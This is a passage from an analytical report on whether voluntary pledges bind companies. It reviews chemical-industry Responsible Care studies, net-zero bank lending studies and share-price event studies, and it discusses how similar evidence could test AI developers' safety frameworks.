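The second row is harder to believe. It covers only some of the accidents in the first row, so its rate cannot be higher, yet the model estimates a rate without the code of 6.70 for the second row and 4.31 for the first. The researchers estimated the two rows separately, so the results need not be consistent, but such a large contradiction suggests that the figures are very imprecise. Both estimated reductions are significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard.

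Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the code helped only in its early years, or that non-members later caught up. The original estimate may also have been too high.

### Adding outside auditors

From 2005, members had to have an independent auditor certify their management systems, and to renew the certificate every three years. Researchers could use this second change to test the effect of the auditors rather than the code itself, by comparing members' plants with others before and after certification became compulsory.

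Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did this for 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no significant effect on accidents, and correcting for selection did not change the result.

Their 2014 draft, which covers 1,460 plants, shows that this result rules out little. It estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.44 to +0.62. Members' plants had about 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so certification could have halved the accident rate or raised it by three quarters. The data include thousands of yearly records but only 55 accidents at members' plants, too few to detect a moderate effect.

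Emissions are easier to study because plants report them every year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. They had concluded the opposite in an earlier draft, which Li and colleagues cited in 2014 as evidence that auditors could succeed where self-assessment had failed. An auditor who certifies a management system may confirm that a plant has a procedure for cutting emissions without requiring any particular cut. Auditors may also go easy on the plants that pay them, a problem researchers have studied in experiments.

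### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

If the early reduction in accidents was real, the most natural explanation is that accidents are expensive for companies. An explosion can halt production, lead to lawsuits and raise insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, and that the code encouraged this through self-audits and pressure from other chief executives. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires new equipment, and much of the pollution in the inventory was legal, so a company saved little by reducing it.

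On this account, the code worked where following it was already in the company's interest. It may have saved lives by making managers notice a problem they had neglected, but that doesn't show it was binding. Pollution is a better test because keeping the promise would have cost money, and none of these studies found that members cut pollution more than they would have otherwise. The accident studies don't measure what companies spent on safety, so some members may have made real sacrifices to prevent accidents.

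Differences in measurement could also explain the contrast. A company can hardly conceal a death, but it has some discretion in estimating its emissions. King and Lenox point out that members may have reported more carefully than non-members and so looked dirtier. Difference-in-differences removes that bias as long as the bias is constant. But if a company measures its emissions more thoroughly after joining, its reported pollution can rise even when its actual pollution does not.

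Managers may also have prioritized the parts of the code that dealt with disasters like Bhopal. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that they tested only the pollution rules.

The evidence on pollution is still stronger than the evidence on accidents. Two teams using different methods found no improvement from membership, while the large reduction in accidents depends on a doubtful instrument and does not appear in later data.

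### The industry's own figures

The industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports a much better safety record for its members. Its *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) describes them as five times safer than manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole.

This need not contradict the higher accident rate at members' plants in the 1990s. The association's injury rate adjusts for how much people work, while Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted serious accidents per plant. In the pollution study, which covers the same period, members' plants averaged 264 employees and other plants 102. Combining these averages with the accident rates per plant gives roughly 6 serious accidents a year per 100,000 workers at members' plants and 11 at the others. Members could therefore have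 had more accidents per plant but fewer per worker. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the code, because large plants may be safer per worker for other reasons.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists a 26% fall in the employee injury rate since 2017 and a 24% fall in the top category of process safety events. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so the figures can't show whether members improved because of the code or because of changes that affected everyone.

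The same problem applies to pollution. The American Chemistry Council cites the long decline in the industry's toxic releases as evidence of "dramatic improvement" on its *Environmental, Health, Safety & Security* page. Releases have fallen, but they were already falling across the industry in the period that King and Lenox studied, when total toxicity-weighted emissions dropped by nearly 50%. Members did not improve faster than non-members over those years.

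Changes in the data can also alter a trend. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had risen by 14%. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reported a 6% fall since 2017. The council says on its web page about these emissions that it has improved the scope and collection of its data. Some of the eight-point difference between the two reports may come from those changes rather than from cleaner plants.

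### What a similar study of AI companies would need

The chemical studies compared thousands of plants. The twelve companies on METR's list would give researchers fewer than fifty company-years, even if every framework dated from 2023. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues had 6,812 yearly records for members' plants and still couldn't tell whether certification had halved accidents or increased them. Counting each AI model separately would add observations, but models from one company share the same managers and policy, so they don't provide independent evidence about whether the policy works.

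Researchers would also need comparable companies without a framework. Chemical companies outside the code often made products similar to those of companies inside it. But an AI developer without a framework may be building much less capable models, so it would have less reason to delay a release, whatever its policy.

A good instrument would be just as hard to find. One candidate is an invitation to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks, since being invited may have pushed some of them to adopt one. But governments had reason to invite the companies with the most advanced models, which might have tested their models more thoroughly anyway.

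AI is easier to study in one respect, because companies publish their frameworks and researchers can usually see who has one and when it took effect. The American Chemistry Council refused Li and colleagues' repeated requests for its membership records, so they had to infer who had belonged between 2002 and 2004.

The most serious gap is that frontier AI has nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory. No public register measures safety conduct in the same way at companies with and without frameworks, with records from before the first frameworks appeared. Such a register might record how long each company tested a model before release, which safeguards it used and what serious incidents followed. Starting one now would not recover the years before 2023, but it would provide a baseline for measuring the effect of later changes, such as a requirement for outside audits, provided that some comparable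 companies remained exempt or adopted the change later.

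## Bank lending before and after climate pledges

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the European Central Bank's loan register, which holds details of nearly every loan from euro-area banks to euro-area firms, whether or not the lender has made a climate pledge. Economists have used these records to test whether banks kept the promises they made when they joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

### What members promised

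The alliance started in April 2021 with United Nations backing. Each member promised to align its lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. It had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner, beginning with priority industries such as the most polluting ones it lent to. Within three years, its targets had to cover all or most of nine industries, including coal, oil and gas, power generation and real estate. Within four years, an outside body had to check the targets.

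The targets applied to "financed emissions", meaning the emissions of the companies a bank funds. A bank could reduce these by lending less to polluters (divestment) or by pressing them to cut their emissions (engagement). Members had to report their own progress and could lose their membership if they didn't. However, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) found in *Business as Usual* no clear penalty for a bank that reported honestly and missed its targets. They still consider the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks.

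The alliance's terms became looser over time. In 2022 some American banks threatened to leave over strict limits on fossil fuels set by Race to Zero, a UN campaign. By February 2023 Triodos Bank, a member, was complaining that those requirements had gone. In 2025 the alliance considered replacing its firm limit of 1.5°C of warming with "well below 2°C", according to Verdantix's *Regulatory Whiplash*. The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally* reports that more than 80% of members voted on a package of changes and 90% supported it. New guidance that April gave banks more flexibility.

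The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak but began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). The remaining members voted to end the alliance, and it closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance on setting targets is still available.

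### Who joined

Sastry and colleagues studied 331 European banking groups, 34 of which had joined the alliance. Members averaged €446 billion in assets, compared with about €30 billion for the others, and accounted for over 60% of bank lending in Europe. Like Responsible Care, the alliance attracted companies with more to clean up. Before it existed, the banks that later joined had 1.39% of their worldwide lending in mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, compared with 0.47% for non-members.

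Members also gained higher ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Their ratings rose by about 0.6 of a notch after the alliance began, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA. Their environmental scores rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. But this part of the study covered only members, so a general rise in banks' ratings would have produced the same result.

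Of the 27 banks in the study that joined in 2021, 23 had set targets by September 2023, according to the study's list. The other four had missed the 18-month deadline for setting them, unless the list is incomplete. Setting targets was the easiest part of the promise, though, and the study mainly examined whether lending changed.

### One borrower, two banks

In an early version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that members had cut lending to their targeted industries by about 20%. Non-members' lending had changed in much the same way, so the pledge did not explain the fall. A bank could still truthfully publish the 20% figure as evidence of progress.

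Suppose banks that signed a climate pledge cut their loans to power companies from €100 billion to €80 billion, while other banks cut theirs from €50 billion to €40 billion. Both groups cut lending by 20%. Power companies may have wanted to borrow less, in which case the banks that signed would have lent less even without a pledge.

To separate the pledge from such influences, the researchers compared members with non-members, before with after, and targeted industries with the rest. This is a triple-difference design, which subtracts one difference-in-differences estimate from another:

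log lending from bank b to firm f in year t = a_bf + c_ft + g_bt + β × (joined × targeted) + e_bft

Here a_bf is the usual size of the relationship between the bank and the firm. c_ft captures anything that affects the firm in that year, including how much it wants to borrow, and g_bt captures anything that affects all of the bank's lending. "Joined × targeted" equals 1 when the bank has joined the alliance and the firm is in an industry the bank has targeted. If members divested, β should be negative.

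For example, a steelmaker and a software company borrow from the same two banks, and only one of the banks joins the alliance. The member then cuts its loans to the steelmaker by 10% and to the software company by 3%, while the other bank cuts its loans by 8% and 1%. The member has cut two percentage points more in both cases, so β is about zero. The member is shrinking its lending in general rather than withdrawing from steel in particular.

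The comparison uses only firms that borrow from at least two banks, which left 2.5 million yearly records from 2018 to 2023. Sastry and colleagues estimated β at +1.2%, a statistically insignificant increase in lending to targeted industries. Members were also three percentage points more likely to start lending to a new firm in those industries, and did not charge noticeably higher interest rates. Because most of these banks' mining loans went to borrowers outside the euro area, the researchers also checked worldwide lending and found no sign that members had reduced mining lending relative to other banks.

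The researchers found no evidence of engagement either. Firms whose main lender joined were no more likely to set an emissions target validated by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the most widely used scheme for companies outside finance. They also matched 844 firms to the EU's carbon market, where companies must report verified emissions. Emissions did not fall significantly more at firms that borrowed mainly from members.

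### Finding no effect and ruling one out

A study can find no effect because there was none or because its data were too noisy to show it. A confidence interval helps to tell these apart. For lending to targeted industries, the estimate was +1.2% and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, was 2.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

1.2 ± 1.96 × 2.0 = −2.7% to +5.1%

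This result is very hard to reconcile with the pledge having caused a 10% cut, or even a 5% cut. If the standard error had been 10 points, the interval would have run from about −18% to +21%. The study would still have reported "no significant effect", but it could not have ruled out a cut of nearly a fifth.

The early version of the paper rejects divestment of more than 2.6%, and the 2024 results put the limit at 2.7%. Two less demanding comparisons in the same paper allow cuts of up to about 4.4%, but all three comparisons rule out a large withdrawal from targeted industries.

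The estimates for lending to targeted industries are precise enough to support the abstract's claim to "rule out even moderate-sized effects", but several of the paper's other results are much less precise.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of membership | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to firms in targeted industries | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.1% |
| Lending to mining firms in the euro area | −0.9% | −13% to +12% |
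| Borrowers' verified emissions | −1.0% | −7.5% to +5.5% |
| Finance for renewable power projects | +9% | −27% to +62% |

How narrow an interval needs to be depends on the expected effect. A borrower cutting its emissions in a straight line from 2021 to zero in 2050 would remove about 3.4% of the starting amount each year, or 7% in two years. The interval for emissions includes an effect of that size, so the study can't rule it out. The interval for renewables is wider still, so the pledge could have led members to increase renewables financing by half without the study detecting it.

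As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of finding an effect statistically significant (80% power) if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors in size. An effect of that size would be roughly a 5.5% change in lending to targeted industries, but a 76% increase in renewable finance.

A study with millions of loan records can still have low statistical power, because loans from the same bank are not independent of each other, just as models from the same AI developer are not. The researchers therefore grouped their standard errors by bank, so the effective sample size depends heavily on the 34 member banks.

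### Doubts about the comparison

Sastry's CV still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025. In *Business as Usual*, a set of slides discussing a later draft, Rachedi (2025) reports the same main conclusions but questions how well the method handles selection. Members were about ten times larger than other banks, and the upheavals of 2020 may have affected large and small banks differently. The triple difference removes anything that changed a large bank's lending to all borrowers, but it would not remove a shock that made large banks lend more to oil companies in particular.

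Rachedi also points out that banks joined at different times, so the method partly compares late joiners with early ones. If a bank that joined in 2021 is still cutting its oil loans by 5% a year in 2023, a bank that joins in 2023 and starts cutting at the same rate will seem to have changed nothing. This bias is probably modest, because most members joined in 2021 and nearly 300 banks never joined.

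In the draft Rachedi discusses, mining's share of lending fell at both members and non-members. Rachedi suggests that all banks may have been reducing their exposure to polluters, some without advertising it. In that case, members were doing what other banks did without a pledge. As with Responsible Care, comparing the two groups would miss any influence the pledge had on non-members.

Rachedi asks why some banks didn't join if joining improved a bank's ratings and had no drawbacks. Small banks may have found that setting and checking targets was too much work for the benefit. American banks also faced legal and political risks. Membership could therefore have drawbacks even if the pledge didn't restrict lending.

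The study's loan data end in 2023, about two years after most members joined, but their first targets were for 2030, so a bank could have planned to make its cuts later. However, Verner, a co-author, says in MIT Sloan's *Banks’ climate pledges don’t add up to change, research finds* that banks "can change their lending very quickly". The study shows that the pledge had not led members to divest by 2023, and the alliance closed before anyone could see whether the 2030 targets would.

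### Syndicated loans

A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with different banks, loans and pledges. It examined 59 of the world's largest lenders from 2015 to 2022, using 269,412 records of syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks make together. Syndicated loans account for less than 15% of the lending in the European study, but they include many loans to big companies outside Europe.

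Hale and colleagues ranked each combination of country and industry from 0 to 100 by its emissions per unit of output, then averaged these ranks across each bank's new loans, giving larger loans more weight. They followed banks for up to three years after they signed a climate pledge and compared them with banks that had not yet signed. The main pledges were two sets of UN principles for responsible finance and a task force's recommendations on disclosing climate risk.

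All the banks moved away from high-emission industries, and signatories did not move significantly further. Banks that signed the older UN principles lent less to polluters on average, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared each bank with its own past. This suggests that banks that already lent less to polluters were more likely to sign. The researchers also checked whether loans to polluters became shorter, since a bank might prepare to withdraw that way, and found no robust change.

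This study is weaker evidence about net-zero pledges than the European one. A bank could follow the disclosure recommendations fully without changing a single loan. The researchers tested net-zero pledges only as an additional check, and again found no significant effect on the mix of loans. Of the 59 banks, 48 signed more than one pledge, so at most 11 never signed any.

Other research did find evidence of divestment. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* (2025) summarises a lecture by the economist Marcin Kacperczyk, who studied 22 global banks that made commitments through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). These banks then lent less to high-emission borrowers, while clients of other banks saw no such reduction. The affected borrowers invested less and held more cash, but barely reduced their emissions.

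These findings may be compatible. Hale and colleagues measured emissions by industry, and the main European test also compared whole industries, so neither would detect a bank moving a loan from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one. Kacperczyk's approach could, because he compared individual borrowers. The European researchers looked for such shifts in power generation as part of their test of renewable finance, but that test was imprecise. The studies also cover different banks and pledges, and Sastry and colleagues warn that results in this field are very sensitive to how researchers define a polluter. It remains unsettled whether some banks divested within industries. Neither Kacperczyk nor Sastry and colleagues found that banks' pledges led borrowers to emit noticeably less.

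### Companies that promised to cut their own emissions

Pledges look more effective when they cover a company's own emissions. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) studied listed companies around the world between 2005 and 2019. Some had made commitments through SBTi and others had reported targets to CDP, a body that collects companies' environmental data. Pfizer, for example, promised to cut emissions from its operations and purchased energy by 20% between 2012 and 2020. The study found that companies' emissions were significantly lower in the four years after a commitment than in the four years before.

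The companies that committed already tended to have low emissions, so the effect on total corporate emissions was small. The published 2025 version of *Firm Commitments* keeps both conclusions.

This is consistent with the results for banks, because a company controls its own factories while a bank has to influence someone else's. It is also weaker evidence that the pledges were binding. A company may announce a target because it has already ordered cleaner equipment, in which case the pledge would not have caused the later fall in emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that commitments led to further cuts, but it is hard to rule out that companies had already privately planned them.

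The choice of starting year can make a target easier still. ECGI reports that companies often measure their cuts from a past year when their emissions were at a peak. Suppose a company emitted 100 tonnes in 2016 and 90 in 2018, when it pledged to cut 20% from the 2016 level. To reach its target of 80 tonnes, it only has to cut 11% from its 2018 level.

Even so, about 72% of the companies Kacperczyk examined were behind schedule on their targets over the past decade, though the targets may still have led them to cut more than they otherwise would have.

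### A loan record for AI

The closest equivalent for an AI developer would combine computing records, test logs and release dates. Computing records would show when the company trained a model and on what scale. Test logs would show which version staff tested, when they finished and what they found. Together with the release date, these records would show how long the company waited before releasing the model and whether its tests were complete by then.

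Researchers could then adapt the triple difference used for banks, replacing targeted industries with models close to a capability threshold and other industries with models far below it. Suppose that after a company adopts a framework, the time from the end of training to release grows by 30 days for models near the threshold and by 10 days for its other models. At companies without a framework, the increases are 25 and 10 days. The estimated effect is (30 − 10) − (25 − 10), or five days. A developer that credited its framework with the full 30 days would overstate the effect, as would a bank that credited its pledge with the full 20% cut.

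Different parties hold these records. A model's release date is public, but the company's original target date usually is not. The developer keeps its own test logs, and outside testers have records only of the tests they ran. A cloud provider knows how much computing power it rented to a developer, but not necessarily what the developer used it for. If a developer has its own data centres, it may be the only party with full records.

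The European loan register covers both banks that made climate pledges and banks that didn't. If an AI company volunteered its logs, researchers would still need, for comparison, the logs of companies that had promised nothing.

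## Share-price reactions to pledges and breaches

Share prices are public and can move within minutes of important news, so researchers can study them without access to a bank's loan records or a developer's test logs. If investors expect a new policy to cost a company money, its share price should fall when they learn of it. Economists measure this with an event study, which estimates how far a share price moves beyond what the overall market's movement explains. The result reflects investors' beliefs about future profits, and investors can be wrong about what the company will do.

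### From a news date to an abnormal return

Researchers first find the day the news reached investors. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, studied American companies that joined two environmental programmes between 1993 and 2008. They found exact dates for 148 announcements that a company was joining and 47 later announcements of emissions targets. They discarded 78 of these 195 because other important news, such as earnings, had come out at about the same time.

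The next step is to estimate how each share normally moves with the market. The standard tool is the market model:

Rⱼₜ = αⱼ + βⱼ × Rₘₜ + eⱼₜ

Here Rⱼₜ is company j's share return on day t, Rₘₜ is the market's return that day, and eⱼₜ is the unexplained part of the share's return. βⱼ measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and αⱼ is the share's average return on days when the market does not move. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from about a year of trading that ended three days before the announcement, and required at least 100 days of data.

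The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the model predicts:

ARⱼₜ = Rⱼₜ − (αⱼ + βⱼ × Rₘₜ)

Suppose α is 0.02% and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1% on announcement day, the model predicts that the share will rise 1.22%. If the share actually falls 0.5%, its abnormal return is −1.72%.

News can leak early or come out after trading has closed, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days. With day 0 as the day of the announcement, the cumulative abnormal return over three days is:

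CARⱼ = ARⱼ,₋₁ + ARⱼ,₀ + ARⱼ,₊₁

If the three abnormal returns are −0.3%, −1.72% and +0.2%, the cumulative abnormal return is −1.82%. A longer window includes more of the reaction but also more unrelated news.

Finally, researchers average the cumulative abnormal returns of all N companies and test whether the average could be due to chance. In the simplest test, s is the standard deviation of the companies' cumulative abnormal returns, and the test statistic is:

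t = average CAR ÷ (s ÷ √N)

With 100 companies and a standard deviation of 3.5%, the standard error of the average is 0.35%. An average fall of 1% then gives a t-statistic of about −2.9. Its absolute value is well above the threshold of roughly 2 that researchers usually require.

### What a fall, a rise or no movement can mean

The size of the reaction depends on what investors already expected and on whether they think the company will keep its word. A simple formula captures both:

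price change = (1 − p) × (b − q × c)

Here p is the probability investors gave, before the announcement, to the company adopting the policy, and q is the probability they give to the company keeping it. The benefit of adopting the policy is b and the cost of keeping it is c, both as fractions of the company's value.

Suppose the developer in the release-date example is worth $1 billion and investors know that its tests will end on day 130. Keeping the policy would cost $18 million, or 1.8% of the company's value. Adopting it brings in a contract worth $5 million in profit, or 0.5%. Before the announcement, investors thought there was a 40% chance that the company would adopt the policy, and they think there is a 50% chance that it will keep it. The share price then changes by 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 1.8), a fall of 0.24%. Anyone who treated that fall as the cost of keeping the policy would underestimate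 the cost by a factor of more than seven.

| Reaction to the announcement | What investors may believe |
|---|---|
| Fall | The company will keep a costly policy; or the announcement reveals bad news, such as managers who care less about profit than investors had thought |
| No movement | The policy is slack; or they expected it already; or they do not believe the company will keep it; or its costs and benefits cancel out |
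| Rise | Customers, regulators or insurers will reward the company by more than the policy costs; or the announcement contains other good news |

An unchanged share price is the hardest result to interpret. If the policy brings no separate benefit, the price change is exactly zero when the policy is slack (b and c are both zero), expected (p is 1) or disbelieved (q is zero). Yet an expected policy may still bind tightly, and a company may keep a promise that investors had dismissed.

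A rise in the share price doesn't rule out a binding policy either. Investors who foresaw both the hospital chain's $40 million contract and the later $18 million cost of waiting would still have bought the developer's shares.

### Climate programmes

The two programmes Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn studied had very different requirements. Climate Leaders, which the EPA started in 2002, required companies to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and set a target for reducing them over five to ten years. The average target was a 16% cut over almost seven years. Ceres, a network of environmental groups and investors, asked companies to endorse ten general principles and report on their progress, without setting a numerical target.

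Shares fell by an average of 1.0% when companies joined Climate Leaders, and by another 1.1% when they announced their targets. Shares of the 20 companies that joined Ceres showed no significant reaction. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn conclude that investors expected the specific commitment to Climate Leaders to be expensive and found the general commitment to Ceres hard to price.

Leaving out the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made prices erratic, 39 companies that joined Climate Leaders had negative cumulative returns and 19 had positive ones. The result for joining therefore doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence on targets is weaker, with 12 falls and four rises, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

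Companies lost an average of $3 billion in market value when they joined, though a few very large companies probably inflate that average. The median company in the programme was worth $28 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost its shareholders $280 million.

It is less clear that the share-price falls measure the cost of cutting emissions. They were larger at companies that gave shareholders fewer rights, and such companies were also more likely to join. Investors may therefore have been reacting partly to evidence that managers would spend shareholders' money on their own priorities. In that case, the price would have fallen even if the target required little. Companies facing more shareholder resolutions on climate change were also more likely to join, which suggests some managers were giving in to pressure.

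The Chicago Climate Exchange, which opened in 2003, demanded more of its members. They made legally binding commitments to cut emissions, traded permits with one another and accepted independent verification. The share prices of 20 companies still showed no measurable reaction when the companies announced that they were joining. That result is consistent with the formula if investors thought preparing for a future carbon law was worth the cost.

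Such a law suddenly became more likely on Friday 26 June 2009, when the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a national system of tradable emissions permits. The vote came after the stock market had closed. Over the next two trading days, the shares of 31 members of the Exchange rose an average of 0.82% more than their usual relationship with the market and their industries predicted. The shares of 41 Climate Leaders companies did not rise significantly.

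The gain for the Exchange's members is significant only at the 10% level, and not at all if the window ends after the first trading day. Its cause is also uncertain. Membership may have forced companies to learn how to cut emissions, or the Exchange may have attracted companies that could already do so cheaply, much as von Stein thought the IMF treaty had screened governments. The Senate abandoned the bill in July 2010, so investors had priced in an advantage under a law that was never passed.

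### The bank alliance

Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when the banks joined. Share prices did not react significantly when other banks joined later or when members left. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem infer that investors first saw the commitment as credible and costly, then lost confidence in it as the alliance weakened its rules and members left.

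But the loan records that Sastry and colleagues studied show no such sacrifice by 2023. If investors sold shares in 2021 because they expected the banks to turn away profitable oil and gas business, they were wrong for at least the first two years. They may instead have expected membership to bring legal and administrative costs.

The founding members also joined together, which makes their average reaction less certain than the number of banks suggests. Anything else that moved large banks' shares that week would have affected many of them at once. When companies' abnormal returns have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes:

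(s ÷ √N) × √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For 100 companies whose returns have a standard deviation of 3.5%, a correlation of only 0.1 between companies raises the standard error of the average return from 0.35% to about 1.2%. The 100 companies then provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Statistical tests can account for the correlation, but they can't recover the lost precision. This was less of a problem for Climate Leaders because companies joined on many different dates.

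The lack of reaction to later signings fits the explanation of lost confidence, but investors may also have expected more banks to sign once their competitors had. The reaction to exits is also puzzling, because if membership reduced a founding bank's value by 2%, its shares might have been expected to rise when it left. Investors may have seen the exit coming, or may have stopped regarding membership as a constraint long before.

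Hartanto et al. examined 102 listed banks around the withdrawals between December 2024 and August 2025. They also found no significant average reaction for the banks that left, although American banks tended to fare better than others. On several exit dates, the shares of banks that stayed in the alliance fell. They conclude that investors saw continued membership as more costly once the alliance began to lose credibility.

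That cost may not have come from keeping the climate promise. American politicians were attacking the alliance at the time, and each departure left fewer members to share the attention. An event study cannot separate the cost of being attacked for belonging to a group from the cost of obeying its rules.

### Accidents and scandals

Share prices can also show what investors think a failure will cost. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn cite Hamilton's 1995 study of the Toxics Release Inventory, which found that companies the press singled out for high emissions lost value after the EPA released the data. For a self-imposed policy, the equivalent is the fall in share price when investors learn of a breach.

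A fall in the share price after a breach can act as the deposit in Schelling's argument if it costs the company more than it gains from the breach. If investors don't react to breaches, as they seem not to when companies miss emissions targets, shareholders provide no such deposit.

Chemical accidents cost shareholders money. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examined 92 accidents reported in newspapers between 1980 and 2000 that caused injury or death and did not coincide with other important company news. After adjusting for market movements, it found that the responsible companies lost an average of 1.01% of their market value over five days. The loss was 2.6 percentage points larger when an accident killed an employee. These figures include repairs, lost production and lawsuits as well as damage to the company's reputation, so they overstate the penalty for breaking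 a promise about safety.

Barnett and King were mainly interested in the other companies. An accident at one plant can make investors expect stricter regulation or higher insurance premiums for the whole industry. As evidence of similar effects elsewhere, Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that a drug recall lowered the value of 50 rival drug companies' shares by 1%, and that General Motors lost more than Ford or Chrysler did when one of them recalled cars.

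To see whether Responsible Care reduced this harm, they followed 735 companies with chemical operations through three periods: before the Bhopal disaster, between the disaster and the code's adoption in 1989, and after its adoption. They excluded the Bhopal accident because it was so extreme. Accidents did more damage to other companies' shares after Bhopal than before, but the damage fell after the code began. Accidents at members' plants, in particular, seemed to do less harm to the rest of the industry.

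So the code appears to have been worth something to investors during a period when King and Lenox found that members cut pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest several ways both could be true. Without making their plants safer, members could lobby regulators together, explain an accident quickly, or hold plant tours that made the next accident less alarming. Investors may also have become calmer because public memory of Bhopal faded in the 1990s, regardless of what the industry did. If they became calmer because they wrongly believed that members were safer, the code would have weakened one of the incentives to prevent accidents.

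### Anthropic's shares on 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86% at $106.45 (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*).

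If Anthropic's shares normally moved one for one with the Nasdaq, the abnormal return would be 15.86 − 1.45, or about 14.4%. If they moved twice as much as the index, it would be about 13%. The shares' earlier behaviour makes either figure weaker evidence that investors welcomed the delay than it first appears.

Nobody can estimate Anthropic's β with any confidence, because the shares had traded for only six sessions. They closed at $97.17 on their first day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026) and at $88.30 on their second (Phillips, *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*, 2026). On 24 November they fell 6.5% (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026) to close at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They gained 10.98% in the last session before the announcement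 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). The approximate prices in the table follow from these figures.

| Session | Closing price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day; 17% above the offer price of $83 |
| 20 November | $88.30 | −9.1% |
| 23 November | About $87.60 | −0.8% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| 25 November | About $82.80 | +1.1% |
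| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |

Six closing prices give five daily changes, far fewer than the 100 that Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn required. Those five changes have a standard deviation of about 7.8 percentage points. With so little data, another day's change would have to differ from their average by about 24 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The rise on 30 November was about 17 points above that average, so it was not statistically significant.

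Investors also had several pieces of news to react to, a problem that more trading history would not solve. Nolan reports that rumours had circulated over the weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. On the Monday, according to 정, Reuters reported that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by 11.9% and 10.1% that day, so investors were clearly trading on something besides a training schedule.

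Amodei's essay also called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. Investors may have thought such laws would slow Anthropic's rivals or favour a company already preparing for them. 정 also suggests that some buyers were looking for a bargain after the shares fell below the offer price the previous week.

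The timing of the rise within the day doesn't establish what caused it. The shares opened 7% higher and closed 15.86% higher, so they gained about 8% during trading hours. That gain could be a delayed response to a long essay, a response to the encryption news, or the momentum of a newly listed share.

Rivals' shares would normally help to separate these explanations, but here they are a poor comparison. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% that day. Good news for the whole AI industry could have lifted both companies. Alphabet's investors could also have been pleased that a competitor was slowing down. In that case, subtracting Alphabet's return would remove part of the effect researchers wanted to measure.

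The size of the gain is another reason for caution. Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion in one day, to $1.42 trillion, and it seems unlikely that postponing one training run by six weeks was worth that much. The share price then rose another 12%, reaching $119.68 on 3 December, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

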